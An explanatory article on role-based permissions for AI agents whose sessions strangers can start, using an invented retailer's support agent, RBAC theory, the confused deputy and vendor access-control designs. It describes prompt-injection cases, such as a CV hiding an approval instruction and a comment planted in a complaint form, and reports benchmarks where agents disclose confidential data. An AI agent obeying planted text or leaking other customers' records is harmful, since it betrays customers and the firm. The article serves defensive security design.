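# Role-Based Permissions for AI Agents and Sessions Started by Unverified Requesters

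## Agents, roles, sessions and requesters

Organisations commonly use role-based permissions to limit what an AI agent can do in their systems. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software operations over several steps. A role is a named set of permissions, such as the right to read customer records, which an administrator assigns to a person or an agent. Organisations have long managed employee accounts this way, and many now do the same for agents. The role determines which operations the agent may perform, but not who may start the agent or what combined effect a series of permitted operations may have. Both gaps matter most when an agent answers people outside the organisation, because the organisation often has not checked who they are.

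Standards for agents are at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* is a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an organisation can keep an agent's permissions to a minimum when nobody can fully predict which actions the agent will need, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has put together from several sources. Their proposed project covers agents inside enterprises and leaves public-facing agents for possible later rounds.

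### Agents, tools and sessions

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to tools, which are operations it can call, such as searching customer records or sending an email. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes how this works. The application gives the model a list of tools and instructions for calling each one. The model writes a message addressed to a tool, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. Some calls, such as sending an email, have effects that are hard to reverse.

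Someone who asks a support agent about a late parcel may set off four or five tool calls without seeing any of them. The agent searches for the customer, opens the record, finds the order, perhaps checks a courier's page, and replies. Microsoft pointed out in security guidance from July 2026 that no single person explicitly approves each step in such a sequence.

A session is one run of the agent, from the event that starts it to its last action, together with everything the agent has read along the way. The definition includes what the agent has read because text that enters the model's input at the second step is still there at the fifth and can affect what the model does. Conventional access control evaluates each request in isolation, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) observes, so it can approve the reading of a confidential document and then approve an outgoing message without considering that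 the agent has read the document.

### Roles, authentication and authorization

A permission is the right to perform one operation on one kind of object. Reading customer records requires one permission and changing them requires another. IDPro, a professional body for people who run identity systems, gives the example of a file share that the marketing department may read and write, the IT department may only read, and no one else may open. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator can grant together. For a support agent, the object is usually a customer relationship management system (CRM), the database where a firm keeps records of its customers, leads (possible future customers) and sales. An agent with a read-only role for the CRM can look up records but not change them.

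Agents' roles tend to gain permissions over time. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the job looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than intended instead of redesigning the role.

Authentication and authorization are separate steps, though a single login screen often hides the difference. Authentication establishes who somebody is. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines defines it as the process by which a person proves control of something that belongs to an account, such as a password or a security key. Authorization is the decision to grant access. A firm can authenticate an employee correctly and still authorize them to read more than they should. It can also authorize people it has never authenticated, as a shop does when its website shows opening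 hours to every visitor.

A firm that uses an agent has to identify both the agent and whoever it is working for. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo, recommends that every agent have its own identifier and credentials, with a link to the user or system operating it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a paper that proposes an authorization system for agents, treats cryptographic identity for running programs as an established technology. A CRM can use this technology to confirm that a call came from the firm's own agent, but not to determine who wrote the email the agent is answering.

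In NIST's usage, a session begins with an authentication event, but an agent's session can begin with a message from anyone.

### An invented retailer

Suppose a retailer has 50,000 customer records in its CRM. It runs a support agent with a read-only role over all of them, a tool for sending email, and an inbox in which any message starts a session. The retailer intends each customer to be able to learn only the status of their own orders. This is the agent's intended scope, the results that the organisation meant a given requester to be able to obtain through the agent.

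Agents triggered by email are an ordinary set-up. Microsoft's *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, a beginners' module for its agent-building product, teaches readers to create a trigger that fires when a new email reaches a monitored inbox. When Microsoft (2024) announced agents of this type, its example was one that responds to an email by looking up the sender's details and earlier correspondence.

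In a normal session, a customer writes to ask where an order is. The agent searches the CRM for the sender, reads the order's status and emails it back. Since the retailer cannot know in advance which customer will write, a single fixed role needs access to every record. The intended scope of a session is only the order entries in the sender's own record, one of 50,000, or nothing if the sender has never bought anything.

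The CRM enforces the role on every call. The intended scope may exist only as a line in the agent's instructions, and Microsoft warns against using such instructions in place of hard authorization boundaries.

### Four kinds of requester

The requester is the person or system whose message or event starts the session. A signed-in employee has authenticated through the firm's own login, so the firm knows the employee's name and job and can attribute the session's actions to that person in its logs. A verified customer has signed in to a customer account, so the retailer knows which record belongs to the requester. That is all it needs to know to apply its intended scope, but it may know little else. It may not even know whether a human is present, because customers can share their credentials with their own agents, and NIST notes that a firm may then struggle to distinguish agent from person.

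A person with a claimed identity has said who they are, but nobody has checked. NIST's glossary describes a claimed identity as a declaration of "unvalidated and unverified personal attributes". Examples include a name at the foot of an email, an order number, and a sender address that the mail system has not tested. An anonymous requester, such as a visitor who types a question about returns into a public chat window, makes no claim about who they are.

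Claimed and anonymous requesters are both unverified, but a claim lets the agent find a customer record. When an anonymous visitor asks about "my order", the agent has no record to open and must ask for more information. If the requester claims a name, the agent can search for it, find a customer who fits, and produce an answer that looks as if it had checked the requester's identity. The match proves only that the customer exists and that the requester knows the name.

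These labels describe how a session began, so the same person can have different labels in different sessions. For example, someone who has been a customer for ten years but emails the retailer instead of signing in is an unverified requester for that session.

When software starts a session, who counts as the requester depends on where the text came from. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* lists triggers such as a new file, a completed task or the passing of a set time, and Microsoft's course material adds a submitted form response. A timer brings in no outside text, but a form response contains whatever a visitor typed. For permissions, the visitor is therefore the requester, even though software passed the message on.

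### Starting a session and planting text in one

Outsiders can reach an agent by two routes that are easy to confuse. An unverified party may start the session through public chat, an inbound email or a form that triggers the agent. At the retailer, this happens when a stranger emails the support inbox. Alternatively, an employee may start the session, and the agent may then read text that an unverified party planted earlier. For example, a stranger might type instructions into the comments field of a complaint form, and the form's contents might be saved in the CRM. The agent would then read those instructions weeks later, when a signed-in employee asks it to summarise the complaint.

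Checking the requester's identity helps against the stranger's email but not against the planted comment, because a verified employee started that session. The planted comment may also do more damage, since the session can have the employee's wider permissions.

On the other hand, whoever planted the text can't directly see what the agent does with it. The agent has to come across the text and follow it, and the data then has to leave through an outbound channel, such as a reply, an email, a link, an image request or a record that others can read. A stranger who starts the session gets the reply by default and can try again. The attacker capabilities listed in *Bounded Agents* include probing for limits by observing which actions succeed and which fail. A direct requester can do this by sending several emails and comparing the answers.

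### Prompt injection

Planted text works through prompt injection, in which the agent reads the text as data but follows it as an instruction. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a recruiting system that instructs a model to assess whether a CV meets the requirements. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model complies.

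Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives a single run of text and predicts what comes next. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which input typed into a web page ran as a database command. Engineers fixed it with queries that mark the input as data, so the database never executes it. David C argues that current models enforce no such boundary between data and commands, and that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix.

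Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker without access to the model plants instructions in material the model is likely to retrieve. They write that the working assumption until then was that the user prompts the model directly. Definitions of prompt injection still vary. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, including one a requester types directly. The narrower sense is more useful for permissions because it identifies cases in which somebody gave the agent orders without the authority to do so.

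A direct requester has a user's authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by their source. A developer's messages outrank a user's, a user's messages still carry authority, and tool results and quoted text carry none by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models likewise includes end users among the "principals" whom the model should help. OpenAI gives a customer service chatbot on an e-commerce site as one example of a product with users, so a stranger who types into the chat window has a user's authority even if nobody has checked their identity.

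Email is harder to classify because an application may present it to the model as a user's message or quote it inside the application's own instruction. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the agent receives an event's content as a message, and the default instruction for a changed database row is simply to use the content. For the retailer, it makes little difference how the application presents the email, because under the *Model Spec* quoted text gains authority when a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to it. An instruction to deal with customers' emails delegates that authority, at least for anything that looks like a customer's question.

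Defences against prompt injection often treat the prompt as trusted and the retrieved data as untrusted, as *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) does. This is reasonable when the system's designer writes the prompt, but a stranger's prompt may contain no injected instruction to filter out. A request for the status of another customer's order can match a legitimate one word for word. *aiAuthZ* reports that a content classifier caught only half of the paper's attack set, because the attacks were authorization failures phrased as ordinary requests. The proportion depends on that set of attacks, but the reason for the misses would also apply to the retailer's inbox.

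Training the model differently helps in part. OpenAI found that teaching models to rank instructions by trust level made them more robust to injections in tool outputs, which is relevant to the planted comment. It also made them more responsive to safety rules in system prompts, so the retailer's agent might more reliably follow a rule to tell customers only about their own orders. But applying that rule to an email requires knowing whether the writer is the customer named in it, and the email's text alone cannot establish that.

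## What a role such as read-only CRM access restricts

A role restricts an agent by limiting what a system will do when the agent's account makes a request. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, proposed role-based access control (RBAC) as an alternative to discretionary access control, in which users decide who else may use the files they control. They pointed out that employees often don't own the data they work with, so they should not be able to give others access to it. A hospital, for example, can let doctors prescribe medicine without letting them pass that right to nurses.

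### The formal model

Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's three rules, a user can act only through an active role, the user must be authorized for that role, and the role must include the action. The rules do not cover logging in, which happens first. They state necessary conditions, so a system can add restrictions. For example, a trainee might have the supervisor role but only some of its usual permissions.

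*Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defines role-based access control with four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). User assignment (UA) pairs users with roles, and permission assignment (PA) pairs permissions with roles. Both relations are many-to-many. Each session s has one user, user(s), and a set of active roles, roles(s). *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) keeps this structure. According to NIST, the proposal became the US industry standard INCITS 359 in 2004.

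If a permission is written as a pair of an operation and an object, (op, ob), the access check is:

allowed(s, op, ob) ⇔ there is a role r in roles(s) such that ((op, ob), r) ∈ PA

The active roles must come from those assigned to the session's user:

roles(s) ⊆ { r | (user(s), r) ∈ UA }

A session may perform any operation that at least one of its active roles permits, and the system refuses all others.

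In this model, Sandhu and colleagues require every session to belong to exactly one known user, who stays the same until the session ends. They treat users as human beings for simplicity, but note that the concept could extend to autonomous agents. In either case, the user has an identifier in the system.

A stranger who emails the retailer has no such identifier, so the retailer has to supply another account as user(s), usually the agent's own. The CRM then checks that account's permissions instead of the stranger's. A single identifier stands in for every customer who writes, which strains the model's assumption of a one-to-one correspondence between identifiers and human beings. Sandhu and colleagues wanted that correspondence because a person with two identifiers could evade limits on how roles combine.

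### Separation of duty and least privilege

Separation of duty divides a sensitive task so that no single person can complete it. The static form restricts which roles a user may have. In Ferraiolo and colleagues' definition, no user may have n or more roles from a given set, where n is at least 2. A firm with four purchasing roles might set n to 3, so that no one can have more than two of them.

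The dynamic form lets a user have conflicting roles but not activate them together. A cashier may also have the cashier supervisor role, which includes approving corrections to an open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the cashier must first deactivate the cashier role, which forces the drawer to close. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had used the word "dynamic" for a finer rule, under which a person may both initiate and authorize payments, but never authorize one they initiated. To enforce that rule, the system must check the user's identity as well as the role.

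Firms can divide work between agents in the same way. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper on authority in agent systems, describes a case handler that can only request payments and a payment reviewer that can only approve them. Either may be a person or a language model, as long as the system can attribute each contribution. At the retailer, the support agent could propose refunds for an employee to approve. The work is no longer divided if one account can do both. Dividing it also covers only the conflicts that somebody has anticipated, and Sandhu and colleagues considered controlling sequences of operations to be outside the scope of RBAC.

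Least privilege is the principle that a user should have no more permissions than the job requires. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe three steps: identify the job, determine the smallest set of permissions it needs, and restrict the user to that set. RBAC makes this easier but can't enforce it, as Sandhu and colleagues note, because an administrator can still configure a role too broadly.

For an agent, the result also depends on how the job is defined. The retailer's role can grant only the access needed to answer customers in general and still be far too broad for any one session.

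### One read and one refused write

A tool call from an agent usually passes through several layers before it reaches a record. The first is the list of tools that the application offers the model. The retailer's list might include searching for a customer, reading an order and sending an email. Salesforce's guide *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* requires developers who build tools for the company's agents to state whether each tool is for agents that serve employees or agents that serve customers, and whether it returns public data. An administrator can use these labels to decide which tools to include.

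The second layer is the access token that the application presents to the CRM. Many systems use OAuth, a standard that lets software act on an account without knowing its password. An OAuth token carries scopes, which name broad kinds of access, such as reading data. A scope can limit what the software may do with the account, but it normally can't grant permissions the account lacks.

The CRM's own permissions form the third layer. They can apply to a type of object, such as orders, to a field, such as a delivery address, or to individual records. The formal model by Sandhu and colleagues allows all of these, since a permission can cover anything from a whole subnetwork to one field of one record. Suppose the retailer's role lets the agent read customers and orders, hides the payment fields, and covers all 50,000 customer records.

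When a customer asks where an order is, the model calls the order-reading tool. The tool is on the list, and the token has a read scope. The CRM confirms that the role grants read access to orders, the status field and this record. It then returns the status, and the agent emails it to the customer.

The same customer then asks the agent to change the delivery address. The agent's tool list should contain no tool for editing orders, so the model should have no way to attempt the change. If a developer has left one there by mistake and the model calls it, a token that permits only reading causes the CRM to reject the call. If the token is also too broad, the CRM returns an error because the role has no update permission, so the model still can't change the address.

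A call succeeds only if every layer allows it, so the agent's effective permissions are the ones all the layers share. This holds only if each layer performs its own check. Microsoft recommends that tools and services re-check roles and scope on every call, because an integration that relies on an earlier component's check becomes the weakest point in the system.

### What read-only access guarantees

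With a correctly configured read-only role, the CRM will not change its records in response to a request from that account, regardless of what the agent has read or how it has interpreted it. A prompt injection may cause the model to attempt a deletion, but the CRM will reject it because the role check is independent of the model. This removes a serious category of harm for a firm that lets strangers start sessions.

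It protects the integrity of the data, meaning that only authorized changes take place. That was the main concern of Ferraiolo and Kuhn, who contrasted it with the military's main concern of keeping secrets. Read-only access does much less for confidentiality, and the access check shows why. Its only inputs are a session, an operation and an object:

- It does not count. If the agent reads 50,000 records one at a time, each read passes the same check as the first.
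- It has no input for the requester. The CRM returns a stranger's order as readily as the customer's own, unless a filter limits which records the session can reach.
- Purpose plays no part in it. An agent might look up an address to trace a parcel, or because somebody wants to find a former partner, and the CRM would see the same read.
- It ends when the CRM returns the data. The role does not control whom the agent then emails.

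The phrase "read-only agent" can mislead, because the role blocks only changes made through the agent's own CRM account. The retailer's agent can still send email, and if the mail system files each sent message in the CRM under the mail system's account, the agent can cause a new CRM record to be created.

### Read-only modes that permit writes

The check doesn't use the name of a role or mode either. An administrator might create a "read-only" role by copying an older one and forget to remove an update permission. A tool named "find customer" might use an account with write access and also update the date of last contact. An agent application's read-only mode might hide only the editing tools and still offer a general query tool that uses an account with full access.

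A database tool meant to be read-only may still allow writes. The tool may open a read-only transaction, a group of operations during which the database refuses changes, and then run whatever query the model supplies. If the query can end that transaction, the database may accept a write in the statements that follow, unless the tool's account lacks write permission.

A role's name and access mode can be poor guides to what it permits. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's banking example, a teller entering a deposit and a supervisor entering a correction may need exactly the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different programs, which record different things. To find out what a mode permits, a firm has to examine the permissions behind it and attempt a write on test data. *AuthorityLens* likewise measures authority separately for each configuration of an agent system. The coding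 agent Codex, for example, has settings called "Ask for approval", "Approve for me" and "Full Access", which can give fundamentally different authority.

### How roles grow

A role that starts as read-only can also gain broader permissions later without anyone deciding to give up the original limit, as in Microsoft's example of a "Reader" role that a team broadened. Microsoft says these changes happen quietly and incrementally, and that teams rarely revisit them.

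In designing RBAC, Ferraiolo and Kuhn expected a role's permissions to change slowly while people joined and left. An agent's role may instead have only one member for years while the team keeps adding permissions so the agent can do more work. Each addition may be reasonable. If the retailer lets its agent correct misspelled addresses, for example, customers will receive more of their parcels. But a stranger's email can then start a session that can change any of 50,000 addresses, under a role that may still be called "Reader".

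Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for reading and writing, with extra approval for high-impact actions such as deletion and export. When a task needs more access, the agent should receive it temporarily and then return to its basic role. Temporary access needs an expiry date, because without one it becomes permanent in practice. Microsoft also advises regular reviews and a new approval whenever the agent's work changes significantly.

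These measures require continuing effort. Sandhu and colleagues already described managing hundreds or thousands of roles as formidable, and roles for small tasks add to the number. Teams choose broad roles because they save that work at the start.

### Limits that exist only in the instructions

The rule against telling one customer about another's order exists only in the agent's instructions, so it depends on the model applying it correctly in every session.

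Giving a model a rule and enforcing that rule are separate problems. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested them separately in a scenario about a service outage at a business customer. A support role controlled which agents could retrieve the firm's policy, but no software enforced the order of remedies the policy set. In one comparison of three designs, agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials of each design, but the design that handed the task to a specialist agent performed substantially worse than the other two.

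*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of the retailer's situation. The Salesforce researchers built two artificial companies inside real Salesforce systems and gave agents two tools for retrieving data, one for structured queries and one for keyword searches. For each company, 240 of the requests were for information the agent should have withheld, such as another customer's phone number or order details, internal sales metrics, or unpublished pricing strategies. A language model judged whether the agent had refused or otherwise recognised that the information was confidential.

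With the standard instructions, which had no added confidentiality guidelines, the agents almost never refused requests for sensitive information. Huang and colleagues then explicitly told them to decline such requests. The table gives the results for the company that sells to other businesses, with task completion averaged over two kinds of customer-facing task in single exchanges.

| Model | Refusals, standard instructions | Refusals, confidentiality instructions | Same instructions, longer conversations | Task completion, standard → confidentiality |
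|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% → 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 26.7% | 12.2% → 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 47.9% | 8.5% → 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 21.3% | 38.8% → 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 28.8% | 18.1% → 17.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.4% | 24.2% | 23.8% | 6.9% → 7.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 20.6% → 22.5% |
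| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.4% | 11.7% | 7.9% | 10.7% → 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 10.4% → 10.0% |

The instruction helped most of the models considerably, but even the best refusal rate was below two-thirds. Its effect on ordinary work varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 5.7 percentage points of task completion, while two models improved slightly. In longer conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 11 points.

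An agent that doesn't refuse a request hasn't necessarily leaked confidential data, since it may try to answer and fail to find the data. These agents failed at most of their ordinary tasks, so they probably disclosed data less often than the refusal figures suggest. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Even so, the agents were allowed to retrieve the confidential data, and only their own judgement restrained them from including it in an answer.

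In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could apply database roles directly. They took two collections of questions about databases and created four roles for each database, ranging from unrestricted read access to access to a few tables. Unlike the retailer's agent, the model did not have to work out who was asking, because it received the user's role along with the question and the access policy. It had to write a database query or refuse. A conventional program determined the right decision by comparing the tables and columns each question required with those the role allowed.

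Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini refused 70.8% of the forbidden requests in the first collection and 76.2% in the second. About 35% of its refusals in the second collection wrongly blocked legitimate questions. Klisura and colleagues then used one model call to write the query and another to check it against the policy, and GPT-4o-mini's refusals of forbidden requests rose to 86.2% and 94.7%. Longer and more complex policies made every approach less reliable. The tested models were fairly small, but they still compare poorly with ordinary access control, because the conventional program that supplied the answer key could have made the decisions itself.

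How much training helps varies. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports false-positive rates from 3% to 27% across eight combinations of model design, training data and company structure. A false positive here is a request that the system allowed but should have refused. The lowest rate came from a pair of models with a simple company structure and synthetic data.

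More recently, *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested how Qwen3-32B, Gemma4-31B-it and Claude Haiku 4.5 respond to pressure from ordinary users in five roles, including an agent doing CRM work under company policies. Simulated users pursued plausible goals that conflicted with the instructions, such as a student with a deadline who wanted complete answers from a tutor. Each model had 240 conversations per role. Failures were concentrated where the instructions required the model to withhold help that the user asked for. The study deliberately searched for conversations that would cause failures, so its results can't show how often failures occur in normal use. But the retailer's rule about other customers' orders also requires the agent to withhold help, and a stranger who wants such an order's status has good reason to keep asking.

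## Whose permissions an agent uses during a session

When the retailer's agent opens an order, the CRM checks the permissions of one account, the session's run-as identity. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, that account belongs to the person who opened the session. With an agent, the builder has to choose whose account to use.

### Three ways to choose the account

Let A be the permissions of the agent's own account and R the permissions of the requester. The effective permissions in the session are then:

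- A, if the agent runs as its own account
- R, if it runs as the requester
- A ∩ R, the permissions that both have, if the system takes the intersection

At the retailer, the agent's own permissions, A, let it read all 50,000 customer records. Suppose a support employee can read those records, issue refunds and open the monthly sales report. If the agent runs under its own account, both the employee and a stranger can use it to read any customer record, but the employee can't use it to issue refunds. If it runs with the requester's permissions, the employee can use it to issue refunds, while a stranger can reach only what is public. If it runs with the intersection, meaning only the permissions that the agent and the requester share, the employee can read customer records but not issue refunds, and a stranger can again reach only public material.

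The intersection works well for a signed-in customer, because R then covers only that customer's record. But the system that checks permissions needs a way to determine R. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that an application's users may sign in through a separate identity provider and have no AWS identity. It recommends passing the user's identity with each call, without letting the agent take over the user's credentials.

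An agent that runs with the requester's permissions can have far more access than its task needs. Salesforce describes this problem for outside agents that connect to a customer's data through its Headless 360 interface. Such an agent gets the signed-in user's rights to create, read, update and delete records, and the firm doesn't control who built it or which model it runs. The design also makes logs harder to interpret. According to NIST, an agent that runs commands under a person's account impersonates that person, which weakens the firm's ability to prove who did what.

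### The confused deputy

Running the agent as its own account creates a problem that Hardy (1988) described in *The Confused Deputy*, using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. The engineers had also given it permission to write files in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. A user who had learned the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, named it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

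The compiler was a deputy because it acted for users but also had its own authority. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. The operating system therefore allowed a write under the licence that should have depended on the user's rights.

The retailer's agent can make the same mistake. If a stranger supplies another customer's order number, the agent passes it to the CRM, which checks only whether the agent's account may read the order.

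If the agent runs with the requester's permissions, a stranger can't use it to gain the agent account's permissions. The Trojan horse, which Hardy called the companion problem, is still possible, because a program gets all the authority of the user who runs it. An employee who asks the agent to summarise a complaint gives it authority in much the same way, and a comment planted in the complaint may then direct the agent to use that authority. Limiting the session to permissions that both the employee and the agent hold reduces the harm by removing those the agent doesn't need, but planted text can still lead the agent to misuse the rest.

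Hardy considered having the compiler inspect file names but rejected the idea because some users could legitimately write to the system directory, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive file in it. Tymshare instead added a system call that let the compiler state which authority it was using. The engineers soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities. If an agent uses this fix and its language model selects the authority for each call, planted text may influence the selection, so ordinary software has to make it.

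Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant the right to use it. A program therefore can't name a file without also showing where its authority over the file comes from. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. The retailer's application might give the agent a capability for a single order instead of a search tool, but it would first have to determine which order the requester is entitled to see.

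### ServiceNow's six checks

ServiceNow, whose software many firms use to handle IT problems and service requests, offers a detailed version of the intersection. In its system, a workflow calls one or more agents, and the agents call tools. Administrators set an access control list (ACL), which determines who may start a component, and a role mask, which lists the roles the component may use once it is running. Some of ServiceNow's documentation calls the masks "role filtering". The company warns customers that people often confuse ACLs and role masks.

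ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* (2026) gives the sequence for a component that runs as a "dynamic user", meaning with the identity of whoever invoked it:

1. The system compares the workflow's ACL with the requester's roles.
2. The workflow's mask removes every role that is not on its approved list.
3. The system compares the agent's ACL with the roles that remain.
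4. The agent's mask removes any further roles that its own list omits.
5. If the tool has an ACL, the system compares it with the roles that are left.
6. If the tool is a skill, which is a custom prompt that a customer has built and published, and has a mask, that mask removes roles in the same way.

The result is:

effective roles = requester's roles ∩ workflow mask ∩ agent mask ∩ tool mask

For a tool that is not a skill, the last term does not apply. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* (2026) adds that masks can only remove roles, so an agent can't use a role the requester lacks even if the mask approves it.

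The masks would leave the same final set of roles in any order. But the order affects the ACL checks, because each ACL is checked only against the roles that earlier masks have left. A mask on the workflow can therefore stop an agent from starting even though the requester has the role that the agent's ACL requires.

The formula compares roles rather than the permissions inside them, so it can be stricter than A ∩ R. Suppose an employee can read orders through a role called "supervisor", while the mask approves only a role called "order reader". Both roles include permission to read orders, but unless the employee also has the "order reader" role, the intersection is empty and the agent can't read them.

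### An employee, a guest and a fixed account

Suppose the retailer builds its support agent this way with five roles. "Articles" permits reading public help pages, "customers" and "orders" permit reading those records, "refunds" permits issuing refunds, and "reports" permits reading sales reports. A support employee has all five roles, and a guest who has not signed in has only "articles". The workflow's mask approves every role except "reports", the agent's mask approves every role except "reports" and "refunds", and the mask of a skill that summarises orders approves only "orders".

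In the last column of the table, the workflow and the agent instead run as what ServiceNow calls an AI user, an account with fixed roles. The retailer has given this account the roles "articles", "customers" and "orders". The table covers the case where the requester passes every ACL.

| Stage | Employee | Guest | Anyone, through the AI user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester's own roles | articles, customers, orders, refunds, reports | articles | any |
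| Workflow's roles | articles, customers, orders, refunds | articles | articles, customers, orders |
| Agent's roles | articles, customers, orders | articles | articles, customers, orders |
| Roles in the order skill | orders | none | orders |

The masks work as intended for the employee, who can't issue a refund or open a sales report through the agent even though the employee's own account permits both. The guest can get answers from the help pages but can't find out where an order is.

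In practice, access controls might stop the guest first. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) describes a "Public" setting for ACLs that admits guests who have not signed in. ServiceNow advises customers to use it sparingly. The requester must also satisfy the ACL of every component attached to the agent, even those the session never uses. If the order skill's ACL requires the "orders" role, a guest who asks only about the returns policy gets no answer. The retailer would have to open the order skill to the public or build a separate agent for guests.

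An AI user avoids these failures. ServiceNow explains that a session that would fail with the requester's roles will succeed with an AI user that has the necessary ones. Administrators can't put a mask on a workflow or agent that runs as an AI user, because they are supposed to choose the account's roles carefully. A mask on a skill still applies, as the last row of the table shows, but the remaining roles are the same whether the requester is an employee or a stranger.

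The system also checks the stranger's access only at the first step, using the workflow's ACL. Once the workflow is running as the AI user, the system compares the agent's ACL with the AI user's roles instead, and this check will normally pass. If the retailer has set the workflow's ACL to "Public", it admits everyone.

Some firms may not have set even that ACL. ServiceNow's earlier releases allowed access to any agent without its own ACL. Newly activated systems now deny that access, but administrators of upgraded systems have to opt in to the change. On an older system, the fixed account's roles may therefore be the main limit on an agent without an ACL.

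The intersection also works differently when an email starts the agent. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025), role masks still apply when an automated trigger starts an agent, but the agent is invoked from a system session with no individual user. The formula's first term is then the system session's roles instead of the email sender's. The masks can still keep the agent away from refunds, but they set the same limits for every sender.

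### Why builders choose a fixed account

An intersection can't contain more than the smallest set in it. When the requester is anonymous, that set is R, so a broader mask or a more powerful agent account won't enlarge the result. A builder who wants the agent to tell people where their orders are must give R more permissions, stop taking the intersection, or establish who the requester is, which replaces the guest's R with a customer's.

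Developers of AI tools for Drupal, an open-source system for running websites, faced the same problem. The Drupal proposal *Allow agents to have permissions, user or a role* explains that agents started by a schedule or another automatic process run as an anonymous user and may lack the permissions to finish their work. It suggests that when a person uses an agent through a chatbot, the agent should be able to use only the permissions they both have. An agent running autonomously would normally use its own permissions.

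Letting an autonomous agent use all of its own permissions is sensible for a nightly job that checks for broken links, because the job has no requester whose rights it could exceed. But an inbound email also starts an agent automatically, so under the same rule a stranger's request runs with all of the agent's permissions.

ServiceNow recommends the dynamic user unless a specific need justifies an AI user. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says the usual reason for an exception is that the agent needs more permissions than the requester has, or different ones. When the requester is anonymous, almost every useful task beyond answering from public pages requires such permissions.

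A fixed account can still be safe if its permissions are limited. An agent that can only read help articles and open support tickets gives a stranger little to exploit, even though the stranger gets all of its permissions. The retailer can't limit its account that much, because the account needs access to every customer's orders.

### Giving guests more access

The alternative is to keep the intersection and give the guest account more permissions. That makes the agent useful again, but it also gives everyone on the internet those permissions, whether or not they use the agent.

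The Hacker News' *One Attacker Has Scraped Both Salesforce and ServiceNow Portals Since 2025* (2026) reports a case with no agent involved. The security company Reco found that a single server had been extracting records from Salesforce and ServiceNow customer portals for more than a year. The targets included telecoms companies, banks, software vendors and public-sector portals. One target logged more than 560,000 events from the server's address, though this doesn't show how many records the attacker took.

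Both products have a permanent guest user, and the system runs requests from visitors who have not signed in as that user. Administrators can restrict this user but can't delete it. At the affected organisations, the guest user could read more than the public site needed, and the attacker's program requested the data directly instead of going through the web pages. Reco concluded that any record the guest user can read is in effect public, even if the site's pages appear to require a login.

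The interfaces were working as designed, so Reco mainly advised reducing the guest user's permissions. Reco sells security for agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, and it didn't name the organisations affected. But the mechanism doesn't depend on how many there were. If the retailer let its guest account read orders so that its agent could answer strangers, a program like this one could collect the orders without messaging the agent.

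### Copilot Studio and Agentforce

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the fixed account often belongs to the employee who built the agent, whom Microsoft calls its maker. When a maker adds a tool that needs a login, the tool can use either the end user's credentials or the maker's. Microsoft enables both options by default, but warns that the maker's credentials might let an end user retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. That account has the access the maker's job requires, which may have little to do with the agent's task.

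Makers choose this option for ordinary reasons. Duffy (2026) wanted his agent to include ServiceNow data in its answers to users. His own read-only access was enough for that, so he switched the tool to his credentials, and it worked. The tool cannot make changes with that access, but anyone who can use the agent can ask for whatever the tool can read with his account.

The maker's credentials can also let other people make changes. In a demonstration by Pentyala (2025), a user asks to register and fills in a form, and the agent creates a database record through the maker's connection. When the maker publishes such an agent, Copilot Studio shows a warning that anyone the maker shares it with can use the original author's credentials.

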